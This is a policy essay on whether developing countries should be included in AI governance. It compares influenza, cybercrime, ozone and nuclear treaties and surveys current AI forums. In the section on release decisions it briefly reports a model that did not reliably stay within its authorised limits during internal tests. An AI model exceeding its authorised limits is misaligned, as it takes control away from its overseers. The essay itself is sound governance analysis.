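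Giving developing countries more influence could also make the world less safe. Abungu and colleagues worry that their governments may come to see highly capable AI as essential for development, and might then support weaker international rules and relax their own to attract companies. Including these governments in negotiations would therefore not guarantee stricter rules, but it would give others a chance to persuade them.

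### The case for small groups

One argument for leaving most countries out of some negotiations is that they have little control over advanced AI. Chesterman describes the most important control points, including computing power, cloud services and model development, as concentrated in a small number of firms and jurisdictions. In June 2026, a single American order made Anthropic withdraw a model worldwide. If the United States and China agreed on a limit for training and enforced it, a dangerous model would not be trained just because Bolivia had not signed.

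Small groups can also agree faster. If each country independently had a 1 percent chance of blocking an agreement that needs everyone's consent, five countries would reach agreement 95 percent of the time, and 193 countries 14 percent of the time. Real objections are not independent, and a few large countries may cause most of the delays, but every additional veto adds another possible delay. Slow talks are a bigger problem if open-weight models need only months to catch up with the leading models.

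Secrecy is another reason to keep a group small. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint safety research can leak sensitive information or help a rival build more powerful systems. Tests of whether a model can assist with biological weapons are especially delicate. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could more safely cooperate on shared protocols and on ways to verify that the other side is keeping an agreement. Two countries can sometimes settle a dangerous matter alone, as in November 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

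Including more countries in talks can also weaken the resulting rules. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would have either many members who promised little or a few who promised a lot. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* quotes earlier researchers' example of a Mediterranean environmental plan that won everyone's consent by dropping any meaningful restrictions. Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, proposes that the world trade system became less effective at promoting trade as its membership grew, because its members decide by consensus.

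The table shows how dilution works among five countries that would accept limits of strictness 9, 8, 8, 3 and 1. Any country outside an agreement adopts no limits.

| Agreement | Total effort | Lowest effort among all five | Lowest effort among the three strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five under one rule | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The three strictest under one rule | 24 | 0 | 8 |
| All five at different levels | 29 | 1 | 8 |

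Suppose two of five countries are reluctant to cooperate. If safety depends on the countries' total effort, leaving those two out raises the total from 5 to 24. If only the three strictest countries can train powerful models, leaving the other two out raises the level of safety from 1 to 8. But if safety depends on whichever of the five makes the least effort, an agreement among three achieves nothing, and even a weak agreement among all five is better.

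The agreement in the bottom row avoids the trade-off between breadth and depth. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that for many problems this trade-off comes from assuming that all members must follow an identical rule. If members can set their policies at different levels, reluctant ones need not hold back the rest. This works for surveillance, where a rich country can contribute more money and laboratories than a poor one. Limits on AI training are less suited to it, because the country that would accept a limit of 9 may refuse if companies can move to the country with a limit of 1.

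Economic theory also explains why large, demanding agreements tend to fall apart. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, notes that in a standard model at most three countries join a climate agreement. A simple version has n identical countries that benefit equally from total effort, while each one's cost rises with the square of its own effort. A country acting alone does 1 unit. Members of a group of m count one another's benefits as well as their own, so each does m units. In suitable units, each member's gain after costs is:

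staying = m²/2 − m + n

If one member leaves, it goes back to doing 1 unit and the others cut back to m − 1 units each. The country that left then gets:

leaving = m² − 3m + n + 3/2

A country in a group of m does at least as well by staying as by leaving only if (m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0, so no group of more than three is stable. With ten countries, each gets a payoff of 9.5 if nobody cooperates and 50 if everyone does. But a country that left the group of ten would get 81.5, because it would benefit from the others' work while doing little itself. A group of three is stable, and its members get 11.5 each.

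The result shows only that small groups are easier to sustain, though it is often taken as support for them. In this example, each member of the group of three gains 2, compared with 40.5 under full cooperation. The model also applies only to tasks where countries' contributions add up. In a weakest-link task, where the smallest contribution determines the outcome, a country that leaves destroys the benefit it hoped to enjoy for free.

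Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* finds that countries will often do better with a treaty that everyone joins, even if it asks less of each of them. Kyoto, the 1997 climate treaty, took the narrower approach and set emission limits for only 38 of the wealthiest countries. According to Anomaly, Barrett argues that this gave more than 150 others a reason to leave the cuts to those 38. Anomaly adds that a broader treaty might have struggled too, because cutting greenhouse gases was very expensive.

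A small group can also grow by rewarding countries that join. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club whose members give one another trade benefits that outsiders do not get. Other countries could join by adopting the club's policies. An AI club could instead offer its members defensive models and warnings about new flaws. But withholding these from other countries would leave their hospitals less protected, and a government that could not afford the club's requirements might regard the offer as a threat.

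### Which tasks need wide participation

The tasks differ so much that one membership list would be wrong for most of them.

| Task | Countries that have to take part | What they would most need |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak surveillance | Nearly all | Laboratories, staff and money |
| Developing vaccines and patches | A few with the necessary skills | Early samples and reports of flaws from elsewhere |
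| Policing attackers | Those where attackers can work and collect money | Trained police and legal cooperation |
| Screening synthetic DNA | Those with suppliers or many benchtop machines | Affordable screening and a say in the rules |
| Controlling training | Those with leading developers, chips or very large data centres | Ways to check one another's compliance |
| Controlling the release of open-weight models | Those whose developers can build dangerous ones | Agreement on what is too dangerous to publish |

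Outbreak surveillance has the clearest need for wide participation and the best precedent for paying poor countries to take part. A global agreement could compensate members that would otherwise lose by joining, or set different obligations for different members, which NYU CIC's *What Makes International Agreements Work* describes as common in existing agreements. Paying a country to report outbreaks would still fail if its government distrusted the people asking or had no laboratory to send samples to.

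For policing and DNA screening, the important members are a medium-sized group of countries that changes over time. Chesterman thinks the strongest argument for a global system is that some problems require collective action or involve bad actors who can move or hide their location. This argument applies well to ransomware gangs and to companies looking for lax rules. It is a weaker reason to include countries that these gangs and companies would have little use for, though those countries can still be victims and may have evidence that police elsewhere need.

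Limits on training the most powerful models can begin with very few states, so for these limits, the claim that excluding developing countries weakens cooperation is mostly wrong for now. A rule that the United States and China both enforced would cover most of the danger, and an agreement among 150 other countries would cover very little without them. It is harder to get the states that can train these models to restrain themselves, and they may have less reason to want limits than the excluded countries do.

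More states will probably become able to build advanced AI as training becomes cheaper and chips spread. A newly capable state that had no part in writing the rules might reject them because it finds them burdensome, distrusts the reasons for them or has a better offer from someone else. An initial group could reduce that risk without giving 193 countries a veto. It could publish its evidence, consult likely future members such as India and Brazil, and set out in advance how others can join.

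## What happened when earlier agreements left countries out

In disputes over influenza samples, cybercrime, the ozone layer and nuclear technology, governments had to decide whether to cooperate under rules that others wrote. Some withheld something other countries needed until they got better terms, while others complained for decades but still followed the rules.

### Influenza samples and vaccines

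Influenza viruses change constantly, so companies need recent samples to make a vaccine that works. Since 1952 national laboratories have sent samples to a network that WHO coordinates. In 2007 the network's leading laboratories for human influenza were in the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia. They chose suitable viruses and passed them to manufacturers, but a country that supplied a virus had no claim to the vaccine made from it.

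By early 2007 Indonesia had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. When its government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without asking, it stopped sending samples. Siti Fadilah Supari, the health minister, argued that Indonesians could not afford a vaccine made from their own virus. The world's factories could make only about 350 million doses of seasonal influenza vaccine a year for more than six billion people, and most of those factories were in rich countries.

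WHO counted 88 human cases of H5N1 worldwide in 2007. Indonesia had 42 of them, and 37 of those patients died. WHO's influenza network received only a handful of Indonesian samples that year, so its scientists knew little about how the virus was changing there. H5N1 never began to spread easily between people, and nobody can show that Indonesia's refusal to share samples caused any deaths. If the virus had begun to spread easily, vaccine makers might have started late or worked from an outdated strain.

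WHO's members began negotiating new terms in 2007. In 2009, a different influenza virus caused a pandemic. Rich countries bought most of the vaccine in advance, which made Indonesia's complaint harder to dismiss. WHO eventually distributed about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries.

In 2011, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine maker that wants viruses from WHO's influenza network has to sign a contract with WHO and accept at least two commitments from a list. It can promise, for example, to donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine, or to sell at least 10 percent at affordable prices. Together, companies also pay $28 million a year towards the network and pandemic preparation. There has been no influenza pandemic since the framework was adopted, so it is uncertain whether companies would deliver while their own governments were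 short of doses.

The framework doesn't cover other diseases, so it gave developing countries no claim to COVID-19 vaccines. South Africa also found that sharing information could hurt the country that shared it. On 24 November 2021 it told WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, which scientists there and in Botswana had identified. Within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before the restrictions.

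South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for good science. Tulio de Oliveira, who led some of the work, warned that laboratories could run out of sequencing chemicals because the travel bans had stopped flights. Unlike Indonesia, South Africa kept sharing its data. The United States lifted its ban at the end of December. Other governments may have concluded that it is safer to report a new variant late, but nobody appears to have measured whether any did.

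The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators have not finished the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is meant to contain the details. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement without the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

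Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. Their ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text, and they now aim to present one to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that the next rounds are in January, February and March. The agreement was therefore still not open for signature in December 2026, 19 months after its adoption.

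Much of the dispute is about genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want to let people download sequences anonymously. If nobody knows who downloaded a sequence, WHO cannot easily tell which company owes it vaccines. Developing countries would then have to share their data with no guarantee of getting anything in return. The argument for anonymity is that researchers who have to register and accept obligations may start later or use another database.

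Genetic sequences also make Indonesia's tactic of withholding virus samples less effective. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, without a sample from a patient. A government that publishes a sequence to warn the world therefore loses much of its bargaining power.

Even the annex's scope is unsettled. The September draft covered pathogens that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency, but it left open a list of examples and whether to exclude influenza. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush because the stakes were so high. But if a pandemic began before the annex was ready, poor countries would have no agreed share of vaccines.

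The comparison with AI is close for biological attacks. If someone used AI to design a pathogen and the first patients were in Indonesia, foreign laboratories would need samples and genetic sequences from Indonesia, as they would in a natural outbreak. For AI models themselves, the comparison is poor because no developing country is the only source of something developers need. In a cyberattack, the nearest equivalent to a pathogen sample is malicious software from a victim's computers, but attackers often reuse their tools, so defenders may find a copy in another country.

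### Two treaties on cybercrime

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001. Countries that join the convention outlaw the same computer crimes and help one another collect electronic evidence. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa took part in the negotiations, but India and Brazil did not.

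A country that was not in those negotiations can still join, on terms that others set. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) reports that the Council of Europe examines the applicant's laws and human rights safeguards. Every existing member must then consent, and the Council's ministers must approve by a two-thirds majority.

India brought its own laws largely into line with the convention but refused to join. EU Cyber Direct, a European research project, explains that India considered the convention discriminatory because India had no part in drafting it. India also thought the rules on legal assistance did not firmly commit members to help, and it opposed a clause that lets investigators get data stored in another member country from someone entitled to disclose it, without going through that country's government.

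Staying out left India with even less influence. The Council of Europe (2016) pointed out that India had the same problems as members in getting evidence from cloud companies, but was neither sharing its experience nor helping to shape the solutions.

Russia circulated a draft UN convention as an alternative in 2017, and two years later it and several other authoritarian states asked the General Assembly to start negotiations. The United States and European countries opposed the plan but lost the vote 79 to 60, with India voting in favour. The General Assembly adopted the finished convention by consensus in December 2024.

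Exclusion from the Budapest negotiations does not fully explain who supported which treaty. South Africa helped negotiate the Budapest Convention and signed it, but never ratified it, citing concerns about sovereignty. Brazil, like India, complained that it had no part in the drafting, yet Brazil joined while the UN talks were under way, as did Nigeria. More than ten countries joined in that period, bringing the total to 78, perhaps partly because Western governments were recruiting members to compete with the Russian proposal. Joining also had practical benefits. When the Council of Europe invited Brazil, it mentioned that Brazil might become a priority for training and other help (*Budapest Convention Brazil invited to accede*).

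No one appears to have counted the investigations that failed because India was outside the Budapest Convention. The measurable effect of the dispute is a second treaty, the UN convention, which mostly repeats the first. According to a Council of Europe analysis cited by Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, eight of the UN convention's articles on crimes were "more or less identical with" the corresponding Budapest articles. The two treaties' investigative powers were also nearly the same.

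The UN convention differs from the Budapest Convention in ways that mattered to countries outside it. It contains an article on national sovereignty and leaves out the clause on foreign data that India disliked. It also has a chapter on technical assistance for developing countries, according to La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito*. *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight*, from Vietnam's state news agency's VietnamPlus, quotes an academic who thinks the treaty challenges the idea that developing countries merely follow rules made by others.

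The UN Convention against Cybercrime attracted 72 signatures when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. India signed on 25 September 2026, a day after Indonesia, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). By early December the total had reached 96, including Australia, Britain, Canada and two-thirds of European Union members, but not the United States. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that only three countries had ratified it. The convention needs 40 ratifications, so it is not yet in force.

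Those three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and all attached conditions. Qatar does not consider itself bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images shared without consent, according to Overheid.nl's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. The articles on grooming and intimate images were among the useful additions to what the Budapest Convention already covered. Countries can therefore join the same treaty but accept very different obligations.

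Human-rights groups think the world would be better off without the new treaty. It requires members to have powers to search computers and intercept messages, and lets them ask one another for electronic evidence of any crime that carries at least four years in prison. A government that imprisons its critics for that long could ask other members for the critics' messages. Members may refuse if they think a request is politically motivated, but a government sympathetic to the one asking might comply. EFF (2025), an American digital-rights group, objects that the treaty has no way of suspending members that persistently violate human rights.

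Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) calls on states not to sign or ratify the convention. It also notes that Vietnam hosted the ceremony during a crackdown on people who criticised the government. Other critics fear that the convention's broad definition of illegal access could expose security researchers to prosecution when they look for flaws to fix. The convention mentions their legitimate work approvingly but does not exempt it, which could discourage researchers whom poorly defended countries need.

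The negotiations did produce some protections. One article of the UN convention rules out interpreting it as permission to suppress free expression, a protection that earlier UN crime treaties lacked. Iran, with Russian support, forced seven rounds of voting to try to remove safeguards, but only about twenty countries voted against the safeguards each time. Most governments, including those of most developing countries, did not side with Iran. But the safeguards depend heavily on each member's own law, and countries can join the UN convention without the prior review of their laws that the Budapest Convention requires.

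Some governments already want to add more crimes to the UN Cybercrime Convention. UN members will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Russia's longer list includes extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI. The European Union, Norway and Britain first want evidence of a gap in existing law. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention can already apply to crimes that involve AI.

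This case is closely relevant to policing AI-assisted attackers, because the same police forces would be chasing the same kinds of criminals. It also partly supports the concern that excluded countries will turn to a rival power. India supported Russia's proposal, but it later signed a treaty that Britain and Canada also signed, and Brazil belongs to one treaty and has signed the other. Under a worldwide AI agreement, governments may use a real threat from hackers to justify punishing speech, which may be a more serious danger.

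### The ozone treaty's money, trade rules and substitutes

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that were common in refrigerators and aerosol cans and that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries could attend the talks, but they had no guarantee of money or technology to replace the chemicals. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could instead delay the cuts by ten years.

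China and India stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused almost all the damage and should pay for the remedy. Together they had about 1.9 billion people, so even at 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person they could have used 570,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the world had used in 1986. Their actual use was far lower, but both expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators. If those refrigerators had used CFCs, much of the rich countries' effort would have been wasted.

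At a meeting in London in June 1990, governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching. If a refrigerator factory needed $3 million of new equipment to switch but would have spent $1 million replacing its old machines anyway, the fund could pay the other $2 million. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its governing committee, and a vote passes only with a majority of each group, so developing countries can block spending decisions they oppose.

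Developing countries had ended nearly all their CFC use by their 2010 deadline. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. Scientists could detect the breach without relying on government reports because they could measure the chemical in the air.

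Along with the fund, the original protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members contributed to this success. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and soon had to stop exporting to them, and the restrictions later extended to products such as refrigerators. Each new member made it more costly to stay out, because an outsider lost another supplier and another market. Barrett gives these trade rules much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership.

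Substitutes also turned out to be affordable. Some electronics companies saved money by cleaning circuit boards without CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the long-term benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at more than $1 trillion even if no other country acted. A treaty is unusually easy to start when it requires rich countries to do something so clearly in their own interest.

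Mexico, Egypt and Kenya ratified the Montreal Protocol in 1988, before anyone had promised a fund, so the grace period and the threat of trade restrictions were enough for them. China and India, whose absence would have done the most harm, joined only after the London deal. This is good evidence that the money mattered to them, but it isn't conclusive, because the restrictions on products were due to start at about the same time.

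Russia's experience is only a rough comparison, but it supports the view that transfers helped countries to comply as well as persuading them to join. Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund and missed its 1996 deadline for ending CFC use. It closed its CFC factories in 2000, after donors had found other ways to pay. Its economy had also collapsed, so lack of money from the fund was only one of its difficulties.

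The fund is a promising model for AI tasks with calculable extra costs. Donors could pay a DNA supplier in a developing country to install a screening system, or a hospital to replace computers that no longer receive updates. The fund would be a weaker model for limits on powerful AI systems. A refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, but a government that agrees not to train a powerful AI system may get nothing equally useful in return. Air sampling can also detect banned CFC emissions, but not a secret training run.

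### Restraint in exchange for nuclear technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is openly unequal. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested weapons before 1967. Every other member must give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, these members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

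The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Eight non-aligned countries, including Mexico, Nigeria and India, sat on the committee that discussed it and won some changes, such as stronger language on peaceful technology. However, the main right the treaty denies most of its members is the right to have nuclear weapons, which five members may keep.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming a group that restricted sales of nuclear technology. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out of the treaty and built weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

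These failures are serious but few. About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only one has announced its withdrawal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Some countries joined the treaty after resisting it for years. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling six weapons, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

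Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty stayed in it even though they were unhappy with its terms. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but the five recognised nuclear states still have most of them and have no agreed date for giving them up. Review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. The countries that joined it also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they could protest without losing the protection it offered.

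The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted despite its unfairness because members have other reasons to stay. A country that left might alarm its neighbours into building weapons too, and it could face sanctions or lose supplies for its nuclear power stations. Japan and Germany rely on American protection. Most members also had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb, so they gave up little by keeping their promise not to.

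A less visible effect of resentment was that some governments kept the rules they had accepted but refused stricter ones. After inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA introduced the voluntary Additional Protocol in 1997 to give them more information and access. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not signed it, and Brazil has linked new obligations to progress on disarmament by the countries that have nuclear weapons. Members of an AI agreement could likewise formally comply but refuse inspections that nobody foresaw at the start.

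The terms of nuclear trade changed most for India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade. India agreed to inspections of its civilian reactors but kept its weapons. It won these terms because it had a large market and was strategically important to the United States. A small country that had honored the treaty since 1970 could reasonably question what it had gained by doing so.

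Sharing civilian nuclear technology also carries a risk. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compared countries between 1945 and 2000 and found that those receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller later found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging. These findings can both be true, since assistance can make weapons easier to build while inspections and the threat of sanctions discourage governments from building them.

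Defensive AI tools carry a similar risk, since attackers can use them too. A nuclear-style bargain would give countries these tools in return for restraint and some supervision. Supervision would be harder than it is for nuclear material, because inspectors can count fuel rods and seal a storeroom, but someone can copy an open-weight model in minutes and leave the original in place.

### What excluded countries can withhold

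| Case | What they could withhold | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Virus samples from their own patients | A promised share of vaccines after four years |
| Cybercrime | Evidence, arrests and votes at the UN | A second treaty, not yet in force |
| Ozone | Restraint by China and India as they grew richer | A fund within three years, with equal votes |
| Nuclear technology | A promise not to build weapons, and support for stricter inspections | Access to peaceful technology, but slow disarmament |

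The influenza and ozone disputes suggest that excluded countries do best when they control something that others need and cannot easily replace. In the ozone case, their demands were also cheap to meet. Unfair treatment made the countries' demands more persuasive, but it was not enough on its own. South Africa had a strong complaint about the Omicron travel bans, but the bans ended only after the variant had spread too widely for them to be useful.

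Four well-known disputes are weak evidence of how often exclusion leads to trouble. Historians and journalists write much more about Indonesia, because it refused to share its virus samples, than about governments that resented the same rules but kept sending theirs. Exclusion may therefore usually lead to no more than complaints.

Many developing countries would have similar leverage in an AI-assisted biological attack. Even a very poor country could have the first patients, and others would want its samples and sequences within days. This leverage is strongest for a new pathogen that spreads slowly, because once infected travellers reach Europe, laboratories there can take their own samples.

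After a cyberattack, a government can withhold evidence or refuse to arrest a suspect. That gives real influence to countries where attackers live or keep their servers, but almost none to a country that has only victims. Tajikistan, for instance, could have refused to share what it knew about the hackers in its railway network, but a private company in Singapore had already found the evidence on the hackers' server.

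The closest AI equivalent to China and India's influence over the ozone treaty is the future ability to train powerful models or host their data centres. India already has some of this influence, and Brazil may gain more. Most developing countries have no comparable prospect in the next few years. They could try to act together, as developing countries did over influenza and patents, but companies can train a model without 100 countries that have no advanced chips. A pandemic response would be much harder without those countries' samples.

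A government could try to use its strong position on outbreaks to improve its weak one on AI, for example by offering faster sharing of samples in return for defensive models and engineers. But if the offer were refused, holding back samples during an outbreak would delay tests and vaccines for the country's own patients as well as everyone else's. Negotiators have also failed for a year and a half to agree on how to exchange samples for vaccines, and adding AI would probably make an agreement take longer. It would be safer to settle the exchange of samples first and seek help with cyber defence separately, even though developing countries would have less to bargain with.

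## Who takes part in AI governance now, and proposals to widen it

Most developing countries have nothing to withhold from AI companies that would give them as much leverage as a virus sample, so their influence over AI depends more on which forums admit them and what those forums can decide. The number of countries in a forum is not a reliable sign of whether it admits developing countries or what it can decide.

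### Where the figure of 118 countries comes from

The claim that 118 countries are outside the major AI governance initiatives goes back to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisory body chose seven initiatives from outside the United Nations:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and of the G20 (both 2019)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
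- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024)

A country counted as taking part in an initiative if its government had endorsed the relevant document, and belonging to the European Union or the African Union alone was not enough. Seven countries took part in all seven initiatives, 68 in some but not all, and 118 in none.

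| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The result depends heavily on which initiatives are counted. The G7 has only seven members, and the G20 is not much easier to join. The advisory body also left out two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, which UN members adopted without a vote. If it had counted them, every UN member would have been included. The figure therefore measures absence from groups started mostly by rich countries. Those groups still matter because their members wrote some of the first international statements about dangerous AI models.

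Only nine of the 118 were among the 60 leading AI nations, according to slides for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity*. The absence of the other 109 did little to weaken limits on training powerful models, but it left many possible victims of an attack without a say in AI governance.

### How many countries went to Geneva

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

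Other counts differ. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, the figure the co-chairs gave immediately after the event, before they had finished their summary. "Over 100" is consistent with 163. In *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 1*, Richardson estimated about 100 countries, but this was one person's estimate from inside a large hall.

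The best available count of government delegations is 163, because it comes from the co-chairs' final summary. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, but its country count may include some countries represented only by companies or campaigners. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, write that all 193 UN members took part, which is the number entitled to attend.

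Only 75 countries had joined any of the advisory body's seven initiatives. If the 163 delegations in Geneva all came from UN members, they included at least 88 of the 118 countries that had joined none. That is a large change in attendance within two years, but attendance does not measure how much any of those 88 governments could influence a company's next release.

### Who can stop a dangerous release

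The company that builds a model still makes most of the decisions about releasing it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. No developing country has a formal vote in such decisions. Companies test for biological and cyber dangers, but a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-1 is based on how much a model helps an attacker and does not account for how well hospitals in the attacked country would cope.

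The US government has the most influence over these companies. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The government uses a classified process to decide which models qualify, and the order does not specify what officials should test for. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning and patching with companies and infrastructure operators. A hospital in Malawi would benefit if the clearinghouse fixed software the hospital uses, but Malawi's government has no equivalent access to models before release.

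On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who caught a dangerous model would protect people everywhere, but the United States is the only government that is party to the accord.

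Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue. Axios and Reuters reported that the two governments used different names for it. The dialogue could matter more than any larger meeting because the two countries hold most of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the American share at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. But an AI-assisted attack on Kenya would be discussed through the channel only if the United States or China chose to raise it.

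### The institute network, summits and rival clubs

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous abilities. In November 2024 ten founding members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, the European Union and Kenya, launched an international network of these institutes. Kenya is reportedly still the only African member. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, cite research that found one African country taking part.

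The network's members can compare test methods and run joint exercises, but they cannot block a model's release. One exercise in 2025 tested models' safeguards in several languages, including Kiswahili. This is useful because a filter that catches a dangerous request in English may miss it in another language. Membership gives Kenya information that its neighbours lack, but it protects Kenyan hospitals only if officials pass the information on and somebody acts on it.

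The international AI summits have included more developing countries from the start. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies made voluntary promises to set their own limits on the risks they would accept from their models.

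Later summits, in Paris and New Delhi, gave more attention to economic benefits. France, a rich country, had already moved in that direction before India was host, so the shift does not show that including developing countries pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda.

The G7 invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to its June 2026 summit as partners. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies joined the leaders for a working lunch. According to Tanner and colleagues, the AI discussions included supply chains and sharing information about incidents. Partner countries can hear about risks and raise concerns, but the seven members adopt the final texts.

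Two rival groups also recruit developing countries. China's World AI Cooperation Organization had 29 signatories by July 2026, and the American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24. Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica in June. Both groups offer technology and investment more than protection from attacks. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants criticised the Chinese organisation for lacking clear commitments and Pax Silica for having no public roadmap.

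After the US government restricted Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. So even countries in an American group are unsure what membership protects them from.

### What the UN can decide

The Dialogue's mandate is to exchange experience and look for common approaches. It cannot ban a model, inspect a company or order anyone to share a defensive tool. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) acknowledges that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, but argues that it can help other countries agree on compatible rules, starting with shared terms and incident reports. Investigators in Brazil could then compare a report from a bank attacked in Ghana with their own records. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

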